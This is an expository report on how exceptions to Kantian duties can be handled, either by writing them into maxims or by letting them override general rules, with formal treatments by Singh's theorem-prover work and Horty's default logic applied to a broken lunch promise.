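# Exceptions to Kantian Duties: Writing Them into Maxims or Overriding General Rules

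## What are a maxim, a duty and an exception?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) judged conduct by the principle behind it, not by its results. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he used "maxim" to mean the principle a person actually acts on, whether good or bad. He contrasted a maxim with a law, the principle on which every rational being ought to act. Roughly, his test of a maxim is whether it could serve as a law.

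Exceptions are an old difficulty for Kant's theory. Most people think that promises bind, but that a promise to turn up for lunch does not bind someone who has to save a life instead. A Kantian can write the emergency into the principle and then test the longer principle, or keep a short general duty and let the emergency override it. The choice between these is now a practical question as well as a scholarly one, because computer scientists have begun to write Kant's test into software.

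### Kant's test and the false promise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form of a maxim as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. This report uses the equivalent wording "in circumstances C, do act A for purpose P", and the part that fills in C is the circumstance clause. Because A and C are types, somebody who borrows from Jan on a Tuesday does not have a maxim about Jan or Tuesdays.

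Kant's formula of universal law is the first of several statements he gave of the categorical imperative, a command that binds people whatever they want. It requires people to act only on maxims that they "can at the same time will" as universal laws. The philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls read the formula as a procedure. A person states the maxim, imagines a world in which everybody acts on it by a law of nature in the circumstances it covers, and checks whether the maxim is conceivable in that world. If it is, the person then checks whether they could rationally will to act on it there.

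Kant's best-known example is the false promise. A man needs money and knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a certain date. His maxim is "when I believe I am short of money, I will get a loan by promising to repay it, though I know that I will not". If everyone who was short of money did this, as if by a law of nature, lenders would know it and nobody would believe the promise. Kant writes that people would "laugh about every such utterance as vain pretense". The man cannot will that everyone follow his maxim while also following it himself, so he may not follow it.

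This is not an appeal to what people would like, though it is easily mistaken for one. Kant allows that the man's policy might suit his whole future welfare, but says that the question is whether it is right. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, warns against reading "can will" as "would want", which turns the formula into a Golden Rule. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought Kant himself made the mistake. He argued that Kant found no contradiction in immoral rules and showed only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone's adopting them. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, replies that bad consequences could produce a contradiction only if a rational being were defined as someone opposed to them. That would put morality into the definition of reason, when Kant was trying to show that reason leads to morality. So a defender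 of Kant has to find the contradiction somewhere other than in bad consequences.

### Where the contradiction lies

On the logical reading, nobody can coherently conceive of the universalized maxim. If all people by nature deceive whenever deceit gets them what they want, and all of them know this, then no practice of giving one's word could ever arise. Yet the man's maxim is to make a promise, which needs that practice, so he is trying to picture a world that both has promises and has none. This reading is attractive because it finds a contradiction in the ordinary sense of the word, but it has trouble with acts that need no practice. Korsgaard considers a maxim devised by the philosopher Paul Dietrichson, of killing any baby born under six pounds. Because it contains no reason for the killing, she replaces it with a maxim of killing babies who cry a lot at night in order to get enough sleep.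 A world where every parent does this is horrible but easy to conceive of. Dietrichson's solution was to let such a maxim pass at the stage of conceiving and reject it at the stage of willing. Korsgaard objects that maxims rejected at that later stage yield only loose duties, and the duty not to kill a child is not loose.

The practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, locates the contradiction in the man's purpose. He is relying on the promise to get the money. If everyone in his position promised falsely, no lender would believe him and the promise would get him nothing. So in willing both his maxim and its universal version, he wills a means and also wills that it not work. Korsgaard argues that this is a full contradiction because, for Kant, a person who wills an end, rather than merely wishing for it, already wills the available means. She writes that the test catches actions "whose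 efficacy in achieving their purposes depends upon their being exceptional", as the liar's promise works because other borrowers are honest.

This reading also rules out some violence. Someone who murders a rival to get a job wants to keep the job, and could not count on keeping it in a world where the next applicant did the same. But the reading does not rule out killing for revenge, because the killer wants the victim dead, and universal vengefulness would not prevent that. Korsgaard concedes the point and thinks that another of Kant's formulas, the one against treating people merely as means, handles such cases easily. The practical reading is therefore incomplete as an account of wrongdoing. It is strongest for promises, which depend on other people's trust.

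On another reading, the teleological one, a maxim fails if universalizing it would set an instinct or a practice against its natural purpose. Kant argues this way about suicide when he says that self-love exists to further life, so a law of ending life out of self-love would contradict itself. Korsgaard replies that a person set on suicide has no stake in whether the instinct works well and can will it away. She finds language for each of these readings in Kant's texts and thinks he may not have noticed the differences.

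Olson adopts the practical reading, as does Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), an earlier attempt to implement the formula on a computer. This report also uses that reading, so a maxim fails the universalization test if everyone acting on it would defeat either the purpose stated in the maxim or a purpose that no rational agent could give up.

Such a verdict depends on facts about the world. Olson's formal proof about the false promise needs three factual premises: that somebody else also wants the money, that a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and that lenders believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. The last is too strong, since people go on making and accepting promises even though many are false. Olson acknowledges the problem and plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". The flaw probably doesn't affect the result here. Every needy borrower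 lies in the imagined world, so the weaker premise that lenders stop believing when most borrowers lie would be enough.

### From a rejected maxim to a duty

A person whose maxim fails the universal law test has a duty not to act on it. The duty is perfect if the maxim would defeat itself as a universal law, and one must never act on such a maxim. The duty is imperfect if the maxim could be a universal law but nobody could rationally will it to be one. A policy of never helping others fails in this second way, so one must help others sometimes and to some extent.

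Getting from here to "never lie" or "never break a promise" takes further argument. The man in Kant's example has learned only that he may not do this act, in these circumstances, for this purpose. If his purpose changes, he has another maxim, which needs its own test. Singh illustrated this with a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs. Singh described two maxims in which somebody knowingly utters a falsehood. One was a lie, whose purpose requires that someone believe the falsehood, and the other was a joke, whose purpose does not. Singh also had the program assume that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. The program proved the lie impermissible and the joke permissible. The proofs establish that the same outward act can fall under one maxim that fails the test and another that passes, but not that real lies and jokes divide so neatly,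 because Singh wrote the difference into the definitions. Olson makes the same point by comparing a murderer to a surgeon who has a willing patient. Both may cut someone with a knife, but if everyone cut willing patients to save their lives, the cutting would still save lives.

Allen Wood goes further in a note to his translation of the *Groundwork*. He holds that, except for the duty to help others, the formula of universal law can only rule out particular maxims and cannot establish a positive duty such as keeping one's promises. He points out that Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* treats promising under enforceable right, and that Kant even denies there that one can demonstrate, or needs to demonstrate, that promises ought to be kept.

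If Wood is correct, anyone who wants to override a general duty must first establish that duty. The universalization test only rules out maxims, which is all that someone who writes exceptions into maxims needs. A general duty such as "keep your promises" needs a further argument, perhaps one showing that each of the usual maxims for breaking promises fails the test, or perhaps one from another part of Kant's ethics.

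### Exceptions, and the lunch promise

Kant observes (at 4:424 in the standard pagination) that when we violate a duty, we still will that it should remain a law generally, not that everyone should do as we do. But "we take the liberty of making an exception for ourselves", or for our inclination, even if only this once. Korsgaard regards this ordinary selfishness as the kind of wrong that the formula handles best.

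An exception of that sort differs from one based on a feature of the case that anyone could cite. Someone who says "I would rather not" is excusing only themselves and does not want to hear it from others. "Someone here will die unless I stay" is a reason that anyone in the same position could give, and whoever gives it has to accept it from others. This distinction fits Kant's definition of a perfect duty as one that permits no exception "to the advantage of inclination". He does not say in that passage whether other grounds could justify an exception.

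A feature does not justify an exception just because anyone could cite it. Kant's false promiser describes himself in general terms, with a maxim that begins "If I believe myself to be in pecuniary distress", and anyone might be in distress. The maxim still fails, because if everyone in distress acted on it, such promises would stop working. So somebody still has to test the maxim that contains the feature or explain in some other way why the feature outweighs the duty.

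Someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch and, on the way, comes across a person who will die without help. Helping means missing the lunch. Hardly anyone thinks the promiser should walk on, so the disagreement is about how to describe what has happened to the promise.

One answer, called specification, is for the promiser to add the emergency to the maxim's circumstance clause. The maxim becomes "When I have promised to meet a friend for lunch and someone will die without my help, I will miss the lunch in order to save that person." The promiser then tests whether this longer maxim can be universalized. If it can, missing the lunch was permissible from the start, and no duty was overridden.

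The other answer is defeat, in which the general duty "keep your promises" stays unchanged, but the threat to a life overrides it or removes its force in this case. The duty is then a default rule, whose conclusion holds unless something in the case blocks or outweighs it.

### Monotonic and nonmonotonic reasoning

These answers rely on different kinds of inference. Most logical systems are monotonic. The encyclopedia article *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) defines this to mean that whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set containing them. Everyday reasoning is often nonmonotonic, so new information can lead us to withdraw a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* uses the stock example of Tweety. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, since birds usually do. If we then hear that Tweety is a penguin,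 we take the inference back, though we still accept that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly.

Defeat works as it does in the Tweety example. The promiser concludes "I should go" from "I promised", then withdraws the conclusion on meeting a dying person, although it is still true that they promised. Specification can remain monotonic, but the promiser then needs a further premise. Suppose the rule is "when I have promised, and nobody will die without my help, go". The promise alone does not support a conclusion, so the promiser must first establish that nobody will die without their help. Discovering a dying person then contradicts that premise instead of overturning an inference.

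Someone who writes every exception into their maxims may still have to revise a verdict after learning more about how the world works. In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from willing it together with its universal version, given the facts about the world. Adding a fact can create a contradiction, and a maxim that was permissible may then no longer be.

### Why a machine's builder has to choose

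A person can wait until a case arises to decide whether to break a promise, but someone building a machine has to write its rules beforehand. Suppose the builder enters only "keep your promises" and "save a life when you can" into the rule base, the stored set of maxims, duties, exceptions and priorities that the machine consults. By plain monotonic deduction, the machine derives both that it must go to the lunch and that it must stay to save a life, and it has no rule for choosing between them. If the builder leaves out the rule about saving lives, the machine goes to lunch. The builder can't avoid the question by leaving out exceptions or rules, because the machine will still behave in some way when the case arises.

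Olson raises this objection to machine-ethics systems that start from a list of axioms such as "do not harm". Their builders assume that people can state their moral intuitions in advance, but new situations keep producing conflicts and exceptions that require further judgment. A machine with only that axiom would classify the surgeon's act as wrong. Olson proposes giving the machine Kant's procedure instead of the list, but concedes that describing an act properly may still require human judgment.

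Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered several ways a machine might apply the categorical imperative. These included straightforward deduction from facts, nonmonotonic logic with commonsense reasoning, and an approach resembling belief revision, in which a reasoner adjusts a whole body of beliefs to accommodate something new. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, argues for something close to specification. When a machine's legal duties conflict, its logic should expose the conflict rather than work around it, so that people can resolve it by explicitly qualifying the duties. Wright bases this on Kant's demand that enforceable laws be consistent, so the argument is strongest for duties that a state could enforce, which probably exclude a promise to have lunch with a friend.

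## How is an exception written into a maxim?

Specification starts from a policy the person already has. For the promiser this might be "When I have promised to meet a friend for lunch, I will go, in order to keep my word." Nothing seems to go wrong if everyone lives by it, so it passes the universalization test. Then the promiser meets the dying person, and following the policy would mean going on to lunch. Adding the emergency to the circumstance clause produces a different maxim, so the promiser tests it from scratch. The new verdict is strict, meaning that it covers every case that fits the maxim, with no "usually" or "other things being equal".

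### Two reasons for missing the same lunch

Suppose instead that the promiser has a bad reason for missing the lunch, and the maxim is "When I have promised to meet a friend for lunch and going has become inconvenient, I will stay away, in order to keep the benefit of the promise without the trouble of going." The promiser benefited because the friend turned down other plans and kept the hour free. Now imagine that everyone drops a lunch promise once it becomes inconvenient, and that everyone knows this. "I promise to come" then means no more than "I'll come if it suits me", and no friend would turn down other plans for that. The promiser would have no benefit to keep, so the maxim fails.

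This verdict depends on how the purpose is stated. Someone who stays away from the lunch only to finish a novel could still finish it in a world of unreliable lunch guests, so on the practical reading the maxim as worded involves no contradiction. Whether that wording fairly describes what the person is doing is a separate question.

When the maxim includes the emergency, the promiser misses the lunch in order to save the dying person. If everyone in that position did the same, people in danger would still get help. Saving them doesn't depend on a friend's trust, so it would still be possible even if people trusted lunch promises somewhat less. That trust probably wouldn't fall much, since emergencies are rare and most friends would already forgive such an absence.

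A maxim also fails the universalization test if a world where everyone acted on it would defeat a purpose that no rational agent could give up. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, sets out the usual argument about help. People cannot carry out all their projects alone, and they often need help from strangers with whom they have no agreement. Anyone who has ends therefore has an interest in a world where people help. A world where everyone stops for the dying serves that interest, so the maxim passes.

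If the maxim of missing the lunch to save a life passes the universal law test, that shows only that the promiser may miss it. To show that they must, a Kantian has to show that the maxim of walking on fails: "When I have promised to meet a friend for lunch and someone will die without my help, I will go to lunch in order to keep my word." If everyone acted on this maxim, it would threaten the agency of anyone who might one day need rescuing. This step is easier to dispute, because Kant's duty to help leaves people some discretion about when to help. A defender has to argue that this discretion runs out when keeping a lunch appointment would mean letting someone die.

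The promiser may not act on the maxim about inconvenience, and that remains true while they are saving a life, because they are then acting on a different maxim. Saving someone is inconvenient, so the circumstances of the two maxims can overlap, but their purposes differ. The verdict on each maxim still stands, though an onlooker who noticed only the missed lunch might think that a rule had given way.

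### Why an exception calls for a revision

The original policy, "when I have promised, I will go", did change, and Korsgaard explains what kind of principle can change in this way by distinguishing three kinds. A general principle applies to a wide range of similar cases. An absolutely universal principle applies to every case of a certain sort, and each case must be exactly of that sort. A principle is provisionally universal if a person takes it to apply to every case of a certain sort "unless there is some good reason why not".

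General and provisionally universal principles both leave room for exceptions. Someone who holds a merely general principle expects some exceptions and need not do anything on meeting one, but someone who holds a provisionally universal principle must revise it, which brings it "a little closer to the absolute universality" sought. Korsgaard thinks provisionally universal principles differ little from absolutely universal ones, since to hold a principle provisionally is to make a mental note that one may not have thought of everything.

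A maxim about a very particular situation is universal in this sense if the person would apply it whenever that situation recurred. Korsgaard even holds that universality requires detail, because any difference that bears on the decision belongs in the maxim. So a maxim can have a long circumstance clause and still meet Kant's demand for law.

She gives two arguments for revising the maxim. The first compares maxims to rough everyday causal laws. We believe that striking a match lights it, and when a match fails we look for what was different, such as damp. That explanation then has to hold for other damp matches too. Similarly, if a threat to a life is why the promiser should miss this lunch, it is a reason to miss other lunches in the same circumstances. The second argument is about what it is to act. If a reason covered only the present case, nothing would distinguish the person's decision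 from an impulse that happened to move them. She concludes that nobody can really will in that way. The second argument is controversial, but the first doesn't depend on it and is enough for someone designing rules, because an exception without an explanation gives no guidance about the next case.

According to *Generating General Duties from the Universalizability Tests*, Kant drew a similar distinction in his unpublished notes. Laws formulated with "mere generality" are approximations that have counterexamples, while laws formulated with universality contain their exceptions as permissive clauses. Kant preferred universality because people would otherwise make exceptions haphazardly instead of by a principle. Writing exceptions into a law in this way is close to specification.

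But according to the same paper, Kant did not follow this advice in the duties he published. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he states a duty and then raises awkward questions about it, but he doesn't go back and rewrite it. After stating the duty against suicide, for example, he asks whether a person violates it by accepting a smallpox vaccination that might kill them, and whether a person with rabies may take their own life. The paper compares such duties to back-of-the-envelope calculations. It also makes the logical objection to Korsgaard that Kant's general duties are the conclusions of arguments, so nobody can sensibly revise one without correcting the premises and deriving a new duty.

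The logical objection seems right about derived duties, but a maxim is a policy that someone adopts, so the promiser can revise the lunch policy without that difficulty. The objection still matters for a rule base that contains derived duties. Its builder should keep each duty's premises and rederive the duty when an exception turns up, instead of editing the stored sentence.

### Singh's formal version

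Singh expressed the test in Dyadic Deontic Logic, a logic of obligation whose basic statement, O{A|B}, means that A is obligatory in context B. The formulas quantify over possible worlds, complete ways things could be. In the table, s is the person whose maxim it is, p ranges over everyone, and w ranges over worlds.

| Notion | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Maxim | M = (C, A, G) | In circumstances C, do act A for goal G. |
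| Willing | will M s ≡ ∀w (C → A(s)) | Wherever the circumstances hold, s does the act. |
| Effectiveness | effective M s ≡ ∀w (will M s ↔ G) | The goal comes about exactly when s wills the maxim. |
| Not universalizable | ∀w ((∀p will M p) → ¬ effective M s) | If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective for s. |
| Well-formed | ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))) | The circumstances do not already contain the goal or the act. |
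| Universal-law axiom | well-formed M s → (not universalizable M s → prohibited M s) | A well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited. |

A maxim includes its circumstances (C), so writing in an exception changes C and produces a different triple. Singh admits that people could tailor C so that a maxim passes the test.

The definition of effectiveness is simpler inside the test because "everyone" includes s. When everyone wills the maxim, s does too, so the maxim is effective only if its goal comes about. The goal of the maxim about inconvenience is to keep what the promise won. That goal fails once everyone wills the maxim, so the axiom yields a prohibition. The goal of the maxim about the dying person is that the person lives. Universal willing does not prevent that, so the axiom yields no prohibition. Singh's axiom applies only to the goal stated in the maxim, not to purposes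 that every rational agent must have, so it would not prohibit walking past the dying person to keep one's word.

Singh implemented the definitions in Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover, adding about 100 lines of code to an existing version of the logic by Benzmüller and colleagues. Singh then ran Nitpick, which searches for small counterexamples. It found a case with one person and one world in which the universal-law axiom is false, so the base logic does not already contain Kant's principle. After Singh added the axiom, Nitpick found a model in which all the axioms hold, so the enlarged logic is consistent.

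This work led to the well-formedness condition. Without it, the axiom makes the logic inconsistent because of maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh regards this as a small philosophical discovery, since such a maxim cannot guide anyone's action.

However, the formula for well-formedness is stricter than Singh's explanation of it. An ordinary "if C then G" is false at a world only if C holds there and G does not. The formula therefore requires that, at every world, the circumstances hold, the goal is unmet and the person does not do the act. But willing the maxim means doing the act whenever the circumstances hold, so this person never wills it. It is then never true that everyone wills the maxim, so the maxim trivially meets the definition of "not universalizable" and the axiom prohibits it. Read literally, the system prohibits every well-formed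 maxim, including the one about saving a life. Nitpick's one-world counterexample has this pattern, with the circumstances true and the act and goal false.

This weakens Singh's proof that joking is permissible. The proof assumes that the joke's maxim is well-formed, so on the literal reading the axiom also makes joking prohibited. The proof's assumptions must therefore contradict one another. The fix is probably to require only that the circumstances do not guarantee the act or the goal at every world. Someone would then have to recheck that the axiom is consistent. The other definitions do not depend on this condition, so a reader can still apply them by hand, as above.

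Singh also ran eight tests on the base logic alone, a formalization that the philosopher Moshe Kroy published in 1976, and Singh's own formalization. The base logic passed none, Kroy's formalization passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. Kroy's passed because it adds something to the base logic and makes obligations hold for everyone alike. The other six tests check whether a system rules out contradictory obligations, treats "must do A and B" as equivalent to "must do A and must do B", prohibits acts that not everyone could do, takes whole maxims as its input, and can prohibit both acts that rest on a convention, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing. Singh wrote the tests and checked the formalization against them during development, so the perfect score is not independent evidence. None of the tests checks whether adding a circumstance to a maxim changes the verdict.

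The test for contradictory obligations bears on exceptions. If "must go and must not go" is equivalent to "must both go and not go", the pair demands the impossible, which the base logic excludes. So a builder who uses Singh's logic cannot let the duties about promises and lives conflict in the lunch case. The builder has to separate them by their circumstances, and specification is the obvious way to do that.

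### How a later fact can change a verdict

Some strict verdicts hold up better than others when the builder adds new facts. A prohibition rests on a contradiction derived from stated premises. For the maxim about inconvenience, the premises are that friends turn down other plans only for promises they believe, and that they stop believing promises that people break at will. If the builder later adds that it is raining, that the friend is forgiving or that someone nearby is dying, those premises still lead to the contradiction.

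A new fact can instead show that a premise was false. Millgram notes that airlines routinely publish schedules they know they cannot keep, yet passengers still believe them and plan around them. A builder who learns this has to remove or weaken the premise that people stop believing habitual falsehoods, and may lose the prohibition too. Millgram suggests that a Kantian could treat the premise as prescriptive, meaning that rational people *should* stop believing once the practice is obvious. That protects the prohibition, but the verdict then depends on how people ought to respond, so a machine dealing with airline passengers would be reasoning from behavior that real passengers don't show.

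Permissions are more fragile because they rest, as in Olson's logic, on finding no contradiction. Under Singh's axiom, a maxim that fails the test is prohibited, but no axiom makes a maxim permissible because it passes. For example, the promiser's original policy of always going to lunch passed while nobody was thinking about emergencies. Once we add the fact that people on their way to lunch sometimes come across someone who needs rescuing, the universal version has everyone walking past, which conflicts with each person's interest in being helped. The policy is then no longer permitted, although no earlier premise was false. Specification is therefore nonmonotonic here, even though each entry is worded as a strict rule.

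Singh considers a similar case, in which a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is, and you lie to protect her. Critics of Kant object that if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the lies. Korsgaard answers that the murderer hides his purpose and supposes that you don't know who he is, so he has no reason to expect a lie. Singh formalized the assumptions behind this argument: the murderer will not search the house if he believes the victim is out, people do not believe what they take to be a lie, and everyone notices when a maxim has become universal practice. Under these assumptions, the lie was permissible.

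But Singh notes in the code that these assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition, so the proof cites only that the murderer's maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door. The verdict doesn't depend on why the lie would still work, so it cannot confirm Korsgaard's explanation. The verdict could also change with different facts. Korsgaard doesn't extend her argument to a murderer who announces his intentions, and thinks the right response to him is to refuse to answer. A builder can therefore mark a prohibition as proved from its premises, but should mark a permission only as unrefuted on the facts considered so far.

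### Exceptions that stop working once they are rules

Millgram thinks that the demand to turn every exception into a rule defeats the reading of Kant developed by Rawls, O'Neill, Korsgaard and Barbara Herman. He argues that governing oneself by the universalization test is itself a policy and so has a maxim, which is to act only on maxims that pass the test when deciding what to do, so as to decide permissibly. That maxim should also pass the test. In a world where everyone follows it, everyone acts on policies without exceptions, and nobody will make an exception for anybody else.

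Millgram then argues that people need exceptions as much as they need help. A parking attendant in Milan refused to let him stop briefly in a permit-only lot to carry his bags upstairs, and he had to change his plans for the day. A former colleague kept skipping high school classes out of boredom, and was able to go to college only because the school did not expel her. The editor of a collection of essays extended a hard deadline for a contributor who had found a late mistake. Millgram thinks such cases are common because other people make their rules without knowing your projects, and you choose your projects without knowing most of their rules, so the rules will rarely suit the projects. If so, nobody can rationally will a world without exceptions, and the policy of always applying the test itself fails the test.

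Korsgaard's provisional universality is the obvious defense, since on her view the attendant would revise the rule. Millgram replies that people plan around rules in a way they cannot plan around favors, so making an exception public can defeat the reason for granting it. If every visitor with a short errand could use the lot, people would count on it, the lot would fill, and the next visitor with heavy bags would find no space. If bright students could skip class by right, they would stop attending, and their work would suffer. If authors knew the deadline was soft, they would start late.

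The lunch promise escapes this objection. Nobody can plan to come across a dying stranger, so a public rule about emergencies doesn't create more of them. People could pretend to have met one, but pretending is a different maxim, and it fails in the same way as the false promise. The objection depends on whether others can bring about the circumstance in order to claim the exception. Millgram accepts that some exceptions survive becoming rules, but judges that people can't get by on those alone. He acknowledges that this is an estimate, and falls back on the claim that we need exceptions about as often as we need help.

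Some of his examples also look repairable. An attendant could adopt the maxim of letting visitors stop for ten minutes while the lot is half empty. If every attendant did this, the exception would end as a lot filled up, and permit holders could still park. The editor's case is harder to repair, because any announced ground for extensions gives authors a reason to rely on it.

Repairs of this kind lengthen the maxim, and Millgram's other objection is that maxims become too long. Suppose everyone revises a maxim whenever it mishandles a case. After enough revisions, people's maxims will resemble the tax code, and people will often be unable to tell whether a maxim would pass the test, or even what it requires of them. The policy then defeats its own purpose, which was to have people act on maxims that pass. The comparison with the tax code is more convincing for laws, which millions of people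 search for loopholes, than for one person's lunch policy with a clause or two added. A computer could store longer maxims than a person can remember, but it would still have to predict what a world governed by them would be like.

A Kantian also cannot shorten a maxim with a catch-all such as "unless an emergency comes up" or "other things being equal". Millgram argues that nobody can say how often such a clause would apply, so nobody can work out what the universalized world would look like, and the test gives no definite result. Korsgaard's "unless there is some good reason why not" has the same problem. The phrase can remind a person to revise their maxim, but the test cannot give a definite result until they replace the phrase with an actual reason.

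Piper (2012), in *Kant's Self-Legislation Procedure Reconsidered*, thinks that Millgram's criticism of Rawls and his students is partly right, because on her reading Kant's principle was never able to generate particular duties. But she argues that Millgram's own position is self-defeating. If he allows exceptions without any principle, he can excuse as many students as he likes. If he allows them on principle, she claims, the only principle available is that self-interest justifies breaking rules when one's ends require it. This is the principle of the free rider, who agrees to common rules while intending to break them for personal gain. Piper argues that it is incoherent in the same way as false promising, because the free rider both relies on a shared practice and rejects it. She also applies Millgram's method to his own reasoning, arguing that if everyone reasoned as he does, "there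 would be no rules to break".

This reply fits Millgram's landlord, who waives his own rule against dogs when that suits him. It fits the editor poorly, because she extends her own deadline openly, for someone else's benefit and for the sake of the book, and is not secretly relying on other editors to be strict. Piper has a stronger point when she asks what principle the editor should use to decide when to stop, because Millgram gives none. But Piper also accepts Millgram's argument that a rule cannot include its own exceptions, and uses it against him, so her reply does not help anyone who wants to write the editor's exception into a maxim.

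## How is a general duty overridden?

The editor in Millgram's example could not announce her exception in advance without giving authors a reason to rely on it. She does not have to write it into the deadline if the deadline is a general rule that other reasons, such as a mistake found late in an essay, can override. Building a machine that reasons this way requires an exact account of how one reason overrides another.

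Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, ask for such an account using nearly the same case as the lunch promise. You are on your way to meet Emma for lunch, as arranged, when you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. You should obviously rescue Max, but they want to know how your two reasons combine to support that conclusion. Many philosophers answer that reasons have something like weight and that the heavier one wins. Nair and Horty find this plausible for simple cases like this one but inadequate in general, because people have to work out whether two acts are incompatible before weighing the reasons for them, and because some facts remove a reason from consideration without outweighing it.

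The idea that one duty can outweigh another is older than these formal theories. According to a textbook chapter, *The Problem of Conflicting Duties*, the twentieth-century British philosopher W. D. Ross tried to resolve conflicts in Kant's ethics by proposing "prima facie" duties, which bind unless a stronger obligation overrides them. Ross relied on practical wisdom to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, but a program needs a more explicit method.

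### Default theories

Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, starts from default rules. A default X → Y supports drawing the conclusion Y from the premise X unless something blocks that step. A default theory ⟨W, D, <⟩ consists of a set of facts W, a set of defaults D and a priority ordering <, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ is stronger than δ. The ordering may leave some pairs of defaults unranked.

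A scenario S is any subset of the defaults, and Horty's definitions pick out the subset that an ideal reasoner would rely on. In the table, Prem(δ) and Conc(δ) are the premise and conclusion of δ, Conc(S) is the set of conclusions of the defaults in S, and ⊢ means "entails".

| Notion | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ) | The facts and the conclusions of S establish the premise of δ. |
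| Conflicted | W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ) | The facts and the conclusions of S rule out the conclusion of δ. |
| Defeated | For some triggered δ′, δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ) | A stronger triggered default rules out the conclusion of δ. |
| Binding | Triggered, not conflicted and not defeated | The default gives a good reason in S. |
| Stable | S = Binding(S) | S contains exactly the defaults that bind in S. |

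The definition of defeat in Horty's slides omits W and compares only the two conclusions. The table includes W because his example of reasoning about priorities, discussed below, depends on it.

A stable scenario is almost always "proper", Horty's term for the right one to rely on. The exception is a scenario that supports itself. A scenario containing the default "if I go to lunch, I go to lunch" would be stable without any evidence, so Horty also requires that the reasoning start from the facts. The conclusions of a proper scenario, together with the facts and everything that follows from them, form an extension, the set of beliefs the reasoner ends up with. Horty reserves the word "reason" for the premise of a triggered default. The promise is therefore a reason to go to lunch, and "keep your promises" is the default that makes it one.

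### Computing the lunch promise

Let P mean that the promiser has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and E that someone will die without the promiser's help. Let G mean that the promiser goes to lunch, and H that the promiser stays to help. The theory has two defaults, δ1 = P → G and δ2 = E → H, with δ1 < δ2. Before the dying person appears, the set of facts W contains P and ¬(G ∧ H), since the promiser cannot do both. Afterwards it also contains E. With two defaults, there are four scenarios to check.

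| Scenario S | Binding(S) before | Binding(S) after |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {δ1} | {δ2} |
| {δ1} | {δ1} | ∅ |
| {δ2} | ∅ | {δ2} |
| {δ1, δ2} | ∅ | ∅ |

Before the emergency, the facts trigger δ1 but not δ2, so δ2 cannot defeat δ1. Only {δ1} matches its own binding set, so the promiser concludes G. Once E is among the facts, the facts also trigger δ2. It is the stronger default, and its conclusion H, together with ¬(G ∧ H), rules out G, so it defeats δ1. Now only {δ2} matches its own binding set, so the promiser concludes H and ¬G.

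The conclusion G is withdrawn, but P is still among the facts and the builder has not changed δ1. This happens whether the person was already dying when the promiser set out or had an accident a minute ago. Ordinarily we would say that the promiser was mistaken in the first case and that the situation changed in the second, but in the theory both are the addition of E.

The fact ¬(G ∧ H) matters as much as the ranking. If the promiser can pull the person out of the canal and still reach the restaurant, that fact is false, {δ1, δ2} becomes the only stable scenario, and the promiser should do both. Nair and Horty warn against first deciding that one ought to do both things and then inferring, because "ought" implies "can", that both must be possible. The machine therefore has to work out what is possible, perhaps by weighing conflicting evidence about transport, before it works out what to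 do.

Suppose instead that the builder leaves out the ranking. Once the emergency arises, {δ1} and {δ2} are both stable, and the theory has two extensions, one with the promiser at lunch and the other with the promiser at the canal. Horty considers several ways to proceed. The reasoner can pick an extension arbitrarily, which he calls sensible though hard to turn into a logic, but then the dying person's rescue depends on the pick. A bolder reasoner accepts as an "ought" whatever appears in some extension, and so concludes that the promiser ought to go to lunch and ought to stay and help. A cautious reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, which includes the statement that the promiser goes or helps, but not which. Without the ranking, none of these approaches gives the machine a satisfactory answer, though people have no doubt about what the promiser should do.

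### Outweighing and excluding

The duty to help a dying person outweighs a promise to meet a friend for lunch. If the friend phones to call off the lunch, the promise no longer binds, but it hasn't been outweighed, because the call isn't a reason to stay away from the restaurant. The promiser could still go there alone.

Horty represents this with a predicate Out, where Out(δ) means that the default δ is excluded. In his theory, an excluded default cannot be triggered. If L means that the friend has called off the lunch, we can add a default δ3 = L → Out(δ1). When the facts are P and L, the only proper scenario is {δ3}. Its extension contains neither G nor ¬G, so the promiser has no duty either way, whereas in the emergency the extension contains ¬G.

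Exclusion can also be selective. Horty adapts a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but choosing it would undermine public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests, and this promise excludes the effect on public education from his decision, however important it is. In the simplified version, the remaining default supports sending his son.

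Several philosophers think that exclusion is only an extreme case of weakening, in which a reason's weight falls to zero. Horty once developed a theory of this kind, in which a default is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. He now objects that any default weaker than the excluded one would then be excluded too. In his counterexample, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major. The captain's order is weaker than the major's, but it still stands, so the soldier should obey it. Similarly, when the friend calls off the promised lunch, the promise no longer counts, but the promiser may still have a weaker reason to go, because the restaurant is good.

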